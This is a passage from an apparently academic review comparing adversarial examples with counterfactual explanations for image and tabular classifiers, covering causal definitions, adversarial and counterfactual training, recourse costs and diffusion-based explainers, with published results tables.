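Freiesleben proposes treating adversarials as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly affect the prediction, which would make it possible to recognise an error without knowing the true label of each new input in advance. He offers this as a direction for research, not a finished definition. If a model *f* is right about the original input *x*, then *f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*), where *t*(*x*) is the true label. Changing only features that have no effect on the true label produces a new input *x′* with *t*(*x′*) = *t*(*x*). If the model's prediction changes anyway, *f*(*x′*) must differ from *t*(*x′*), so the model has made an error.

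People with more pets may repay more often because pets are expensive and their owners tend to be richer, but buying two more pets does not make an applicant more likely to repay. If the model was right to refuse him before, it is wrong to accept him afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the false salary. Earning more may help a person repay, but writing a higher figure on a form does not, so the applicant's true label stays the same. The causal approach handles the false salary better than an approach that attaches the true label to the numbers on the form.

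This reasoning does not identify every error, however. If people needed a salary of €30,000 to repay, the model would be wrong to approve the applicant after a rise from €28,000 to €29,000. Salary does affect repayment, so the change is causally relevant, but the model's salary threshold is too low. A definition limited to irrelevant features would miss this case, which is an adversarial example under Freiesleben's original definition. The reasoning also does not cover inputs that the model had already misclassified.

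The main difficulty is getting the causal knowledge. Even a diagram of which variables affect which is extremely difficult to obtain, and a full causal model also gives an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. Freiesleben thinks that partial knowledge would often be enough, and in the loan example the bank only has to know that pets do not affect repayment. He sees the work of Ballet and colleagues on falsified loan applications as a first step. But they measured a feature's importance by its correlation with the outcome, and the number of pets could correlate strongly with repayment without affecting it.

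Freiesleben suspects that causal models of individual pixels may be the wrong way to describe images. No pixel in a photograph causes the animal in front of the camera to be a panda. If this meant that pixels were causally irrelevant, every change of label would be an error, even the change from 6 to 5 after someone redraws a 6 as a 5. He suggests using causal models of larger things that the pixels make up, such as objects. To apply such a model, researchers would first need a reliable way to tell which objects a set of pixels shows, which is the task they built the classifier to do.

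## Whether more robust models yield better explanations

Freiesleben's perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. No real classifier is perfect, but training can make one more robust, so that small changes to an input are less likely to flip its output. If researchers search for counterfactuals in the same way and change only how they train the model, any difference in the counterfactuals they find must come from the model.

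### Why images and tables give different results

Freiesleben blames errors on images on sparse training pictures and wide gaps between classes. The small number of classes adds to the problem. A digit classifier has ten answers for about 10^1888 pictures, so it has to extend those answers across huge regions where it has no training data. Freiesleben adds that a search there often finds realistic pictures of a kind the model has never seen, since meaningless pictures tend to be farther away.

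The number of features also matters in its own right. Shifting every feature by 0.1 can add up to 78.4 times the average weight in a picture of 784 pixels, but only 2 times in a credit application with 20 fields. To flip a decision on the application, a search usually has to change some field noticeably, so the result reads like advice, whether or not the advice is good.

### Competing accounts of adversarial examples

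Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and their accounts have different implications for explanations. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability that contain no training or test pictures. This would explain how a network can do well on test pictures yet fail on almost identical ones. Counterfactuals from such regions would reveal little about how the model treats real cases, and the obvious remedy would be to search for counterfactuals near real data.

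Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this account in favour of local linearity, in which many tiny effects add up. On their view, an adversarial change reflects how the model weighs its inputs, even if a person sees only noise. Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. According to Freiesleben's summary, they argued that adversarial examples lie slightly outside the real data, where a tilted decision boundary passes close by.

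Suppose that a picture has two features, a stroke that is −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and a corner pixel that is always 0. A classifier with the score *x*₁ + 10*x*₂ has a tilted boundary and still gets every real picture right, because the corner pixel adds nothing to the score. The smallest change that takes (−1, 0) to the boundary is about (0.01, 0.10), which alters almost only the corner pixel. A classifier with the score *x*₁ alone agrees with the first on all real pictures, but its smallest change is (1, 0), which is ten times as long and alters only the stroke. Both changes describe their models correctly, but only the second would make sense to a person.

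Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a more radical account. They argued that adversarial changes exploit patterns that really do help to predict the class, but that people can't see. They define a feature φ as any function that turns an input into a number. With the two classes coded as *y* = −1 and *y* = 1, they distinguish:

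> useful features: the average of *y*·φ(*x*) is above zero
>
> robustly useful features: the average of *y*·φ(*x* + δ) is above zero even for the worst allowed change δ to each input

A useful feature that fails the stricter test is non-robust. For example, suppose the brightness of each of 400 pixels averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the sum of all 400 pixels has an average of 40 in one class and −40 in the other, with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.2 toward the other class swaps the two averages, and the accuracy drops to about 2%.

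The main evidence for this account is an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then adopted that label as correct. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures, and the networks classified unaltered test photographs well. If the changes had exploited only the quirks of the original network, the new networks could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

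In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until it produced similar activations to the training image in the last hidden layer of a robust network. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When the researchers made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the networks trained on them were accurate but had almost no robustness.

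If this account is right, an adversarial example can be a truthful explanation, because it shows which features the model uses. A method that forces explanations to look sensible would hide them. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot make explanations both faithful and meaningful to people without changing how they train the model. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that these features are more than accidents of one training set, since they help to classify new pictures. But Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes, and that Nakkiran had made some that do not use predictive features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks represent more features than they have neurons.

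### How adversarial training changes the search

Adversarial training replaces the usual training goal with:

> minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) for any change δ no longer than ε

For each training input, the training algorithm searches for the change within ε that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed input. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps of the fast gradient sign method and moves the input back inside the limit whenever a step goes too far.

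In the example with the stroke and the corner pixel, suppose ε is 0.5 in L2 distance. The tilted boundary is 0.1 from every real picture, so an attack could flip them all, whereas the upright boundary is 1 unit away, so no attack would succeed. Adversarial training therefore favours the upright boundary. After training, the same search alters the stroke instead of the corner pixel. Several of the competing accounts predict this improvement, so the success of adversarial training does not show which of them is right.

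*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives another reason to expect better explanations from robust models. It cites a finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can arbitrarily alter an ordinary classifier's gradients without affecting its accuracy. The gradients that guide a counterfactual search may therefore be meaningless even when the model is accurate. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because the attacks used in training depend on them.

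### Evidence from images

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to make and edit pictures. They raised the score of a chosen class by projected gradient descent, as an attacker would, but allowed larger changes. With robust classifiers trained on pairs such as horses and zebras, or apples and oranges, this process changed colours, textures and stripes in ways that people can recognise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that the same process makes imperceptible and meaningless changes when used with ordinary classifiers.

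Two automatic measures of picture quality gave conflicting results. The Inception Score uses another classifier to measure how varied and easy to classify the pictures are. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259, above the 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, but below the 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower scores are better. The robust classifier's pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that their pictures had a high Inception Score because they are "essentially adversarial examples", which can also make other classifiers overconfident. A high score from a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a picture would make sense to a person.

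The robust ImageNet classifier was also only 45% accurate, so a model can produce recognisable features of a class and still be poor at identifying it. One robust classifier for horses and zebras failed to make convincing changes to images, apparently because it relied on the background instead of the animal. Although the image editing failed, the result would help an engineer understand the classifier.

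Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, applied the idea to counterfactual explanations. They set a limit on the L2 distance from the original image and searched within it for the image where the model's confidence in a chosen class was highest, rather than searching for the smallest change that flips the output. Features of the chosen class appeared when the network was robust, whereas an ordinary network's confidence rose at once but only fine-grained noise appeared.

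Their own training method, RATIO, combines adversarial training with a second loss term for unrelated pictures. It finds a small change to each unrelated picture that makes the network too confident, then trains the network to give every class the same probability. This is meant to keep confidence low until features of a class are visible. The table compares the methods on three sets of photographs, including a simplified version of ImageNet. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies, the share of test pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack but not after it.

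| Photographs | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right until attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 90.8% | 70.4% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | 91.1% | 73.3% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.5% | 0.0% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 70.6% | 43.2% | 27.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | RATIO | 69.2% | 45.6% | 23.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 96.6% | 0.0% | 96.6% |
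| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 93.5% | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | RATIO | 93.9% | 49.2% | 44.7% |

The attacks on the two CIFAR sets could change a picture by an L2 distance of 0.5. If that change were spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 colour values, each value would move by about 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

These figures measure robustness, not the quality of the explanations, which Augustin and colleagues illustrated with example pictures. They called robustness necessary for visual counterfactuals. That may be true of searches that change pixels directly, but a search through a generative model can produce realistic changes without a robust classifier. They also observed that when the limit on changes is large enough, the changes tend to add features of the new class, so the picture's true class changes or becomes ambiguous. Such pictures are no longer adversarial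 examples under their definition or Freiesleben's.

In 2021, Schut and colleagues combined adversarial training with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. *Counterfactual Training* describes plausible counterfactuals as almost trivial to generate for such models. Averaging may help because separately trained networks are less likely to share a meaningless pattern.

### Counterfactual training

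Adversarial training improves explanations only as a side effect. The method in *Counterfactual Training* also trains the model directly to have plausible counterfactuals. Its goal has four terms:

> minimise classification loss + λ₁ · divergence + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · size penalty

The classification loss penalizes wrong answers on the training data. The divergence is a finished counterfactual's score for its target class minus the score of a real member of that class. If a counterfactual scores 5 for "approved" and a real approved applicant scores 4, the divergence is 1. Training reduces it by lowering the counterfactual's score and raising the real applicant's. As the counterfactuals become more like real cases, these two effects increasingly cancel out.

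The adversarial loss penalises the model when it does not give the original label to a nascent counterfactual from early in the same search. The size penalty sums the squared scores in the divergence. Without it, the model could keep reducing the divergence by making those scores more extreme. In tests on artificial data, a weak size penalty often made the counterfactuals less plausible.

Each round of training takes a sample of cases and assigns each a random target class. The method searches for a counterfactual for each case, stores the finished counterfactuals and the early steps of the searches, and then updates the model on a mixture of these and ordinary training data. If a feature such as age cannot change, the method copies the counterfactual's age to the real case before comparing them. Age then has no effect on the divergence between the two, which encourages the model to rely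 more on other features. Altmeyer and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, this makes a linear model relatively less sensitive to the feature that cannot change.

They compared the method with ordinary training of the same small networks, which had one hidden layer, on four artificial data sets with two features, four real tabular data sets and MNIST. To find counterfactuals, they mainly used ECCCo, a search designed to reflect what the model has learned. They measured implausibility by the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases of the new class, and by the mismatch between the overall distributions of counterfactuals and those real cases. Cost is the L1 distance from the original input. In the table, negative figures are improvements, and an asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

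| Data | Distance to real cases | Mismatch of distributions | Cost with protected features | Cost without protected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26% | −51% | −16% | +27% |
| Circles | −59% | −94% | −43% | −40% |
| Moons | −20% | −8%* | −5% | −33% |
| Overlapping clusters | +2%* | +28%* | −41% | −12% |
| Adult | 0%* | −34% | −4%* | +5%* |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | +33% |
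| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | −27% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | +22% |
| MNIST | −6% | +70%* | +35% | +41% |

The paper's headline result, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from the artificial circles dataset, where the mismatch was already so small that it rounds to zero for both kinds of training. The 63% reduction on California Housing, where the task is to classify house prices, is more informative. On MNIST, the second measure was too noisy to be useful, but the counterfactuals shown became recognisable digits.

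With protected features, the cost fell by an average of 18.5%, which the paper reports as 19%. Without them, it rose by an average of 1.7%. The protection mechanism doesn't fully explain the reduction. On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious payment problems, the cost fell by 66% even though the network became more sensitive to age, the protected feature. On the credit card data, sensitivity to age fell to zero but the cost rose.

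The figures for how large a change people need also include only successful searches. When no features were protected, the share of searches on Adult that succeeded fell from 99% to 68%. If searches failed mainly for people who needed large changes, the figures are too low. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that longer searches would succeed more often.

Counterfactual training improved robustness on all the real data sets. Some of the ordinary networks dropped to almost zero accuracy under attack, while those with counterfactual training stayed much more accurate. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

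To find out which term was responsible, the researchers trained some networks without the divergence and others without the adversarial loss. Either term alone could improve both plausibility and robustness. In the best settings, most of the gain in plausibility came from the divergence, perhaps partly because it had twice the weight of the adversarial loss. Adding the adversarial loss helped further on Adult and MNIST, but on the two credit data sets the full method did not improve plausibility more than its separate terms did. Robustness and plausibility therefore tend to improve together, but comparing counterfactuals with real cases seems to make them plausible more reliably than robustness alone does.

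### Mixed results on tables

Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, tested adversarial training by itself. This Delft bachelor's thesis, supervised by two of the researchers who later developed counterfactual training, compared ordinary networks with networks trained against weak, medium and strong attacks. One set of counterfactual searches stopped as soon as the new class reached a probability of 50%. The other continued until the gradient was almost zero or the search had taken 1,000 steps, to show what the network had learned about the class as a whole. The last two columns give the average implausibility of the resulting counterfactuals. These averages can be compared only within a data set.

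| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Just past the boundary | Continued search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST | Strong adversarial | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| California Housing | Ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| California Housing | Strong adversarial | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, robust training reduced implausibility by 6% just past the boundary and by 43% in the continued search. On California Housing, it reduced implausibility by 29% just past the boundary but raised it by 17% in the continued search. Weaker adversarial training produced the same pattern. Robust training therefore made the nearby counterfactuals, which people would normally receive as advice, more plausible on both data sets. It did not make the housing model represent the class as a whole more realistically.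 Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the region of highest scores away from the real data.

A likely reason for the difference is that adversarial training assumes that no change smaller than ε affects the true label. This is usually safe for digits, because few pictures of a 3 are that close to a picture of a 9. House prices and incomes have no such gap. Suppose people repay a loan if they earn at least €29,000, and ε is €1,000. Training may raise an income of €28,500 to €29,000 but keep the label "will default", and lower an income of €29,500 to €29,000 but keep the label "will repay". No model can predict both labels for the same income. This fits the loss of accuracy in the experiment, which was 8.6 percentage points on California Housing but only 1.2 on MNIST.

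### The cost of reversing a decision

Robustness can hurt people who want to reverse a decision. If no change smaller than ε can flip a refusal, the applicant has no counterfactual closer than ε. When the same distance measures both the size of an attack and the applicant's effort, making the model robust around the applicant's input removes any recourse requiring less effort than ε.

In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) measured the effect of adversarial robustness on recourse in German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with eight values of ε from 0 to 0.3, then searched for recourse with several methods, including those of Wachter and colleagues and C-CHVAE. As ε rose, the recourse they found required larger changes on average, and fewer searches reached the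 desired decision. The average success rate was zero when ε was above 0.2. The searches had limited resources, so they may have missed options that some people had.

The paper's experiments are stronger evidence than its theorems. The theorems put an upper bound on how much the cost of recourse under the ordinary model can exceed the cost under the robust one, but they do not prove that the cost is higher under the robust model. The result for linear models also uses a formula for the counterfactual with an extra factor of λ, the same error as in the preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

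Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) replied in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* that the problem is using one ε for every case. Some cases are close to the other class, so a small change should be able to flip the model's prediction. Adaptive training gives each case its own ε, which grows after an attack fails and shrinks after one succeeds. A related method, max-margin training, is designed to increase the distance between correctly classified cases and the decision boundary, concentrating on those closest to it.

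Hardy and colleagues compared both adaptive methods with ordinary training and with training at four fixed values of ε, using the Adult dataset and two credit datasets. For each model, they searched for recourse for 1,000 people with unfavourable predictions. Recourse required smaller changes with both adaptive methods than with a fixed ε, and with max-margin training the changes were almost the same size as with ordinary training. In the searches where they measured closeness to real cases with favourable outcomes, recourse also brought people closer to those cases with the adaptive methods than with a fixed ε.

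This protection was weaker than a fixed ε provided against attacks within the limit used in training, but it declined more gradually against larger attacks. Hardy and colleagues were surprised that max-margin training improved robustness with hardly any increase in cost. This may be because they measured robustness on everyone in the test data but cost only for people with unfavourable predictions. A model could become harder to attack mainly by moving its boundary away from people it already approves.

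How hard the advice is to follow does not by itself show whether robust training has harmed applicants. As Hardy and colleagues point out, easy advice that gets a loan approved without making the applicant more likely to repay is bad for both the borrower and the lender. If a bank's model stops counting pets, applicants can no longer get approved by buying two more, but doing so would not have helped them repay. However, a borderline applicant who could have become reliable by earning €50 more is worse off if the model now requires €1,000 more.

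### How far the two kinds of input separate

For image classifiers, robustness does make counterfactual explanations more distinct from adversarial examples. When no small change can fool a classifier, the search for a counterfactual has to alter the picture more, and by the time the output changes, the picture often shows features of the new class. The closest input with a different output is then less likely to be a misclassified one. But robust training does not fully separate the two, even for the kind of attack used in training. The adversarially trained network of Augustin and colleagues still had adversarial examples within the perturbation limit for 20% of the test pictures from CIFAR-10 and 46% of those from restricted ImageNet, and for these pictures the closest input with a different output is still likely to be misclassified.

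For tabular data, a greater distance is weaker evidence that the new decision is right. None of the recourse studies checked whether people who followed the advice would have repaid their loans or earned more. The studies measured the size of the change, the success of the search and sometimes the distance to real cases.

Robust training also produces a different model. If a bank uses an ordinary model to refuse an applicant but a robust one to explain the refusal, the explanation may be easy to understand but wrong about why the applicant was refused. To benefit from the clearer explanations, the bank would have to use the robust model for its decisions too, and accept any loss of accuracy and any added difficulty for applicants trying to reverse a refusal.

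## Whether requiring realistic inputs separates explanations from attacks

Adversarial training improves counterfactuals by changing the model. A bank that wants to keep its model can instead restrict the search to realistic inputs, and many researchers think that this restriction is what makes the result an explanation. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, for example, describe the closest counterfactuals as similar to adversarial examples because nothing guarantees that they are plausible. They recommend a search with a second condition:

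> minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′* and *p*(*x′*) ≥ δ

Here *y′* is the desired class, *p* estimates how common inputs like *x′* are among real members of that class, and δ is a threshold that someone has to choose. If realism separates explanations from attacks, this search should return only explanations.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a test that does not require estimating how common an input is. They were concerned that a classifier still classifies inputs in regions where it has no training data. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, may have a small pocket of approvals inside a region of refusals, even with no approved applicant from the training data nearby. A search for the closest counterfactual can end in such a pocket. A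 doctor could likewise receive an explanation that has no basis in any existing case, which Laugel and colleagues considered useless and possibly dangerous.

A counterfactual is called justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the classifier assigns the same class to every point on the path. A computer cannot check every point, so in practice a chain of points replaces the path, each less than ε from the next.

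To measure the risk around a given input, the procedure first finds the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. It samples many random points no farther from the input than this case and keeps those that the classifier assigns to the case's class. Points within ε of each other join the same group, and the group that includes the training case is justified. Other groups may connect to a training case farther away, so the procedure widens the search area to the next nearest training case, samples again, and repeats until every group has reached a training case or stopped growing. The risk is the share of counterfactuals in the original area that never connect to a training case.

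The table gives the results for random forests of 200 trees and for a support vector machine, another common type of classifier. An input counts as exposed if it has at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby.

| Data | Classifier | Inputs exposed | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | Random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices | Random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
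| Boston house prices | Support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism | Random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

These figures are for random points, which a real search might avoid. Laugel and colleagues therefore ran three published counterfactual methods on inputs with a risk of at least 25%. On the recidivism data, 94% to 98% of the results were justified, so the methods did much better than random sampling would have. The lowest figure was 63%, for two of the methods on the iris data, and the next lowest was 67%, on the half-moons. The iris figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because a single flower with a risk of 25% would have raised the average for a test set of 45 flowers to more than 0.5%.

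The test identifies one kind of bad explanation but does not detect attacks. With a linear score, all approvals lie on one side of a flat boundary, so every counterfactual connects to every approved applicant. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never has unjustified counterfactuals. The applicant who falsely reports two more pets therefore passes the test. So does the picture with the altered corner pixel, from the earlier example of a classifier with a tilted boundary. Its stroke can grow and its corner pixel can fade until it matches a real picture of the other class, without the label changing. Laugel and colleagues also reported that their ongoing experiments suggested adversarial examples meet their definition of justified.

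### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

Laugel and colleagues designed their procedure for data with few features. For images, researchers usually rely on a generative model to keep the search realistic, as C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack do. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, turned an ordinary attack into a method for explaining image classifiers, called ACE. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. Such models can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. ACE uses one as a filter instead, and the search becomes:

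> minimise loss(*f*(*F*(*x′*)), *y′*) + λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)

The filter *F* adds a limited amount of random noise to a picture and then removes it, and the classifier receives only the filtered picture. In each of 50 rounds, ACE calculates how every pixel of the unfiltered picture affects the classifier's output, tracing the effect back through all the denoising steps. It then changes the pixels by projected gradient descent, but with no fixed limit on the size of the change. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, Jeanneret and colleagues stopped adding noise at step 5 of 50, which kept most of the face intact.

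The filter removes fine detail, including the faint patterns that ordinary attacks add, because the noise obscures it and the diffusion model fills in texture typical of real photographs. It also removes anything unlike the diffusion model's training images. A change that the filter removes cannot affect the classifier's answer, so the search has to make changes that survive, such as a different mouth. The classifier's weights stay the same, which avoids the loss of accuracy that adversarial training often causes.

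The filter can also alter details irrelevant to the decision, such as hair. In a second stage, ACE marks the area where the picture has changed most and runs the denoising again, restoring the original photograph outside that area at each step.

On CelebA, more than 99% of ACE's results changed the classifier's answer about whether a person was smiling or young. Their Fréchet Inception Distance for smiling was 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME, an earlier diffusion method. Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out that this score overstates how realistic the results are, because most pixels come straight from the original photographs. Compared with a separate set of photographs, ACE's results scored 3.97 and DiME's 4.89. ACE was less successful on ImageNet, where it changed the answer in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair of classes and the distance function.

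The same kind of filter works for attackers. In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) also ran projected gradient descent through a diffusion model to make adversarial images that people would be less likely to notice.

### Concepts and deepfakes

Two papers from 2026 present realism as a safeguard against producing attacks by accident. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* warns that a search for a visual counterfactual can "collapse into an adversarial attack". Its method, C-VCE, adds to a diffusion model a layer that estimates human-readable attributes of the picture, such as "smiling". The user switches an attribute on or off, and the diffusion model redraws the picture to match. A mask limits the changes to the areas most relevant to that attribute.

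The study compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a method guided by a separate classifier, on the task of adding a smile. C-VCE changed pixels by 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its pictures, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. The two scored almost the same on realism (11.42 and 11.65, where lower is better), but C-VCE changed an outside classifier's answer slightly less often (97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8%).

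Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, explain the decisions of deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. They write that the search for an explanation "reduces to an adversarial attack" unless the changes are required to be visible and plausible. Their method uses a rectified flow, an image generator that turns noise into pictures along straighter paths than a diffusion model does. It converts a deepfake back into noise and then generates a picture from that noise. During the later steps of generation, it nudges the picture towards being classified as real. It uses a map of the regions that most influenced the detector to concentrate the changes there.

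The main measure, COUT, shows how efficiently a change reverses the detector's classification. It copies the changed pixels into the original picture in ten batches, largest changes first, and tracks the detector's scores for the two classes. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the first few batches are enough to reverse the classification. Ntrougkas and colleagues compared the methods on 400 manipulated pictures from each of two collections, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. They could not get a stable result from DISC, an older method, for one of the detectors.

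| Pictures and detector | Counter-DECEIVR | Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | DISC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, EfficientNet | 0.815 | 0.437 | 0.189 | −0.095 |
| FaceForensics++, Swin | 0.754 | 0.729 | – | −0.089 |
| Celeb-DF, EfficientNet | 0.607 | 0.298 | 0.457 | −0.105 |
| Celeb-DF, Swin | 0.990 | 0.802 | – | 0.185 |

Counter-DECEIVR reversed at least 95% of the verdicts, while ACE reversed only 50% to 65%. Without the map of influential regions, Counter-DECEIVR reversed all of EfficientNet's verdicts on FaceForensics++, but COUT fell from 0.815 to 0.617 because the changes spread across the picture.

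None of these measures can distinguish an explanation from an attack. A one-pixel attack that made the detector confident would have a COUT close to 1, because the decisive pixel would be in the first batch. The study measured realism by comparing the counterfactuals with the deepfakes they came from, which mainly shows how little the images changed. A successful counterfactual is also still a fake, a manipulated face that an image generator has edited and the detector now classifies as real. By Freiesleben's error criterion, it is therefore an adversarial example if the change is small enough. Ntrougkas and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help someone evade a detector, but point out that an ordinary attack would do so with fewer resources.

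### Realistic adversarial examples

The deepfake study is unusual because editing a fake cannot make it real, but realistic adversarial examples also exist for ordinary image classifiers. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for them in handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. They trained a separate generative model for each class, so that any picture from the model for the digit 8 should be an 8. They then slightly changed the picture's latent code to increase the classifier's error. The resulting changes are easy to describe, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar, and the classifier gets the changed pictures wrong.

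Stutz and colleagues also showed why plausibility seems to separate explanations from attacks. They found that the distance from an ordinary adversarial example to the nearest realistic picture was almost as large as the whole change made to the original picture. The attack had therefore moved the picture nearly straight out of the set of realistic pictures. A plausibility requirement excludes most of the attacks that made adversarial examples famous.

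Requiring realistic inputs cannot exclude adversarial examples that are themselves realistic, because these are ordinary mistakes. Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to realistic adversarial examples is essentially the same as accuracy on new pictures. If a classifier gets some real photographs wrong, a search confined to realistic photographs can find those too. The generative models in the study were imperfect, so some of the altered pictures were not entirely realistic, but Jeanneret and colleagues found an example using real photographs. ACE's counterfactuals had suggested that a classifier for smiling relied on high cheekbones. When Jeanneret and colleagues tested the classifier on photographs of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones, it labelled the person as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. They called high cheekbones "a realistic adversarial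 feature".

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, used a different definition to measure how often realistic counterfactuals are adversarial. They trained a copy of each classifier to imitate the original, starting from different random weights. They counted a counterfactual as adversarial if it changed the original's answer but not the copy's, which they took to mean that it exploited a chance feature of the original's weights. The table shows the share of successful counterfactuals that also changed the copy's answer. All four methods use a diffusion model to keep pictures realistic, and SCE is the researchers' own.

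| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Smiling, with a misleading copyright tag | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Cancer in tissue images | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

In the last two tasks, the researchers gave the classifier a false clue. In one, a tag in the corner of the photograph went with smiling, and in the other, all the malignant tissue came from one hospital. Many of the changes that the three older methods made in these tasks worked only on the original classifier. ACE's pictures were also often hard to tell apart from the originals, so its filter did not ensure a visible change.

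In addition to using the diffusion filter, SCE trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, so small local irregularities have less influence on the search. In a test on artificial pictures of squares, 96.1% of results passed with the diffusion model and 41.4% without it. Requiring realism therefore removed many adversarial results in this test, but it was not enough by itself in the other tasks.

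SCE has an advantage on this measure because it searches with one copy of the classifier and the test uses another. The measure also cannot replace a check of the true label, because adversarial examples often transfer between models and so could pass the test. And an oddity that only the original classifier has may be what an engineer needs to find before using that classifier.

### Convincing pictures of a flawed model

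Requiring realistic inputs can also hide the features a classifier uses. This objection also follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples. If a digit classifier responds to noise but the search can return only realistic digits, an engineer may conclude that the classifier recognises strokes as a person would.

In the example of the stroke and the corner pixel, a generator trained on real pictures will keep the corner pixel at 0. The classifiers with the tilted and upright boundaries then both change their answer when the stroke passes 0, so a search through the generator returns the same counterfactual for both. The engineer would not find out that the tilted classifier reacts ten times as strongly to the corner pixel as to the stroke.

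A defender of realistic counterfactuals could reply that the two classifiers behave identically on real pictures, so there is nothing to report. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to know how the classifier will treat ordinary cases, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what will happen when a camera has a faulty pixel or an attacker adds a dot.

*Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that methods based on generative models often produce explanations that do not match how the classifier decides. The 2026 methods include examples. C-VCE almost never put a beard on a woman's face, because that combination is rare in CelebA. It changed the outside classifier's answer in only 1.3% of these cases, while L-DVCE did so in 74.8%. The study presents C-VCE's behavior as respect for the data. But L-DVCE's results show that the classifier will readily label a woman's face as bearded,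 which someone who relied on C-VCE alone would not know. In one of Counter-DECEIVR's stronger edits, a person's glasses disappeared. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute such changes to the image generator's bias toward typical faces rather than to evidence that the detector used. Such changes are a serious problem for explaining deepfake detectors, which increasingly rely on traces too fine for people to see.

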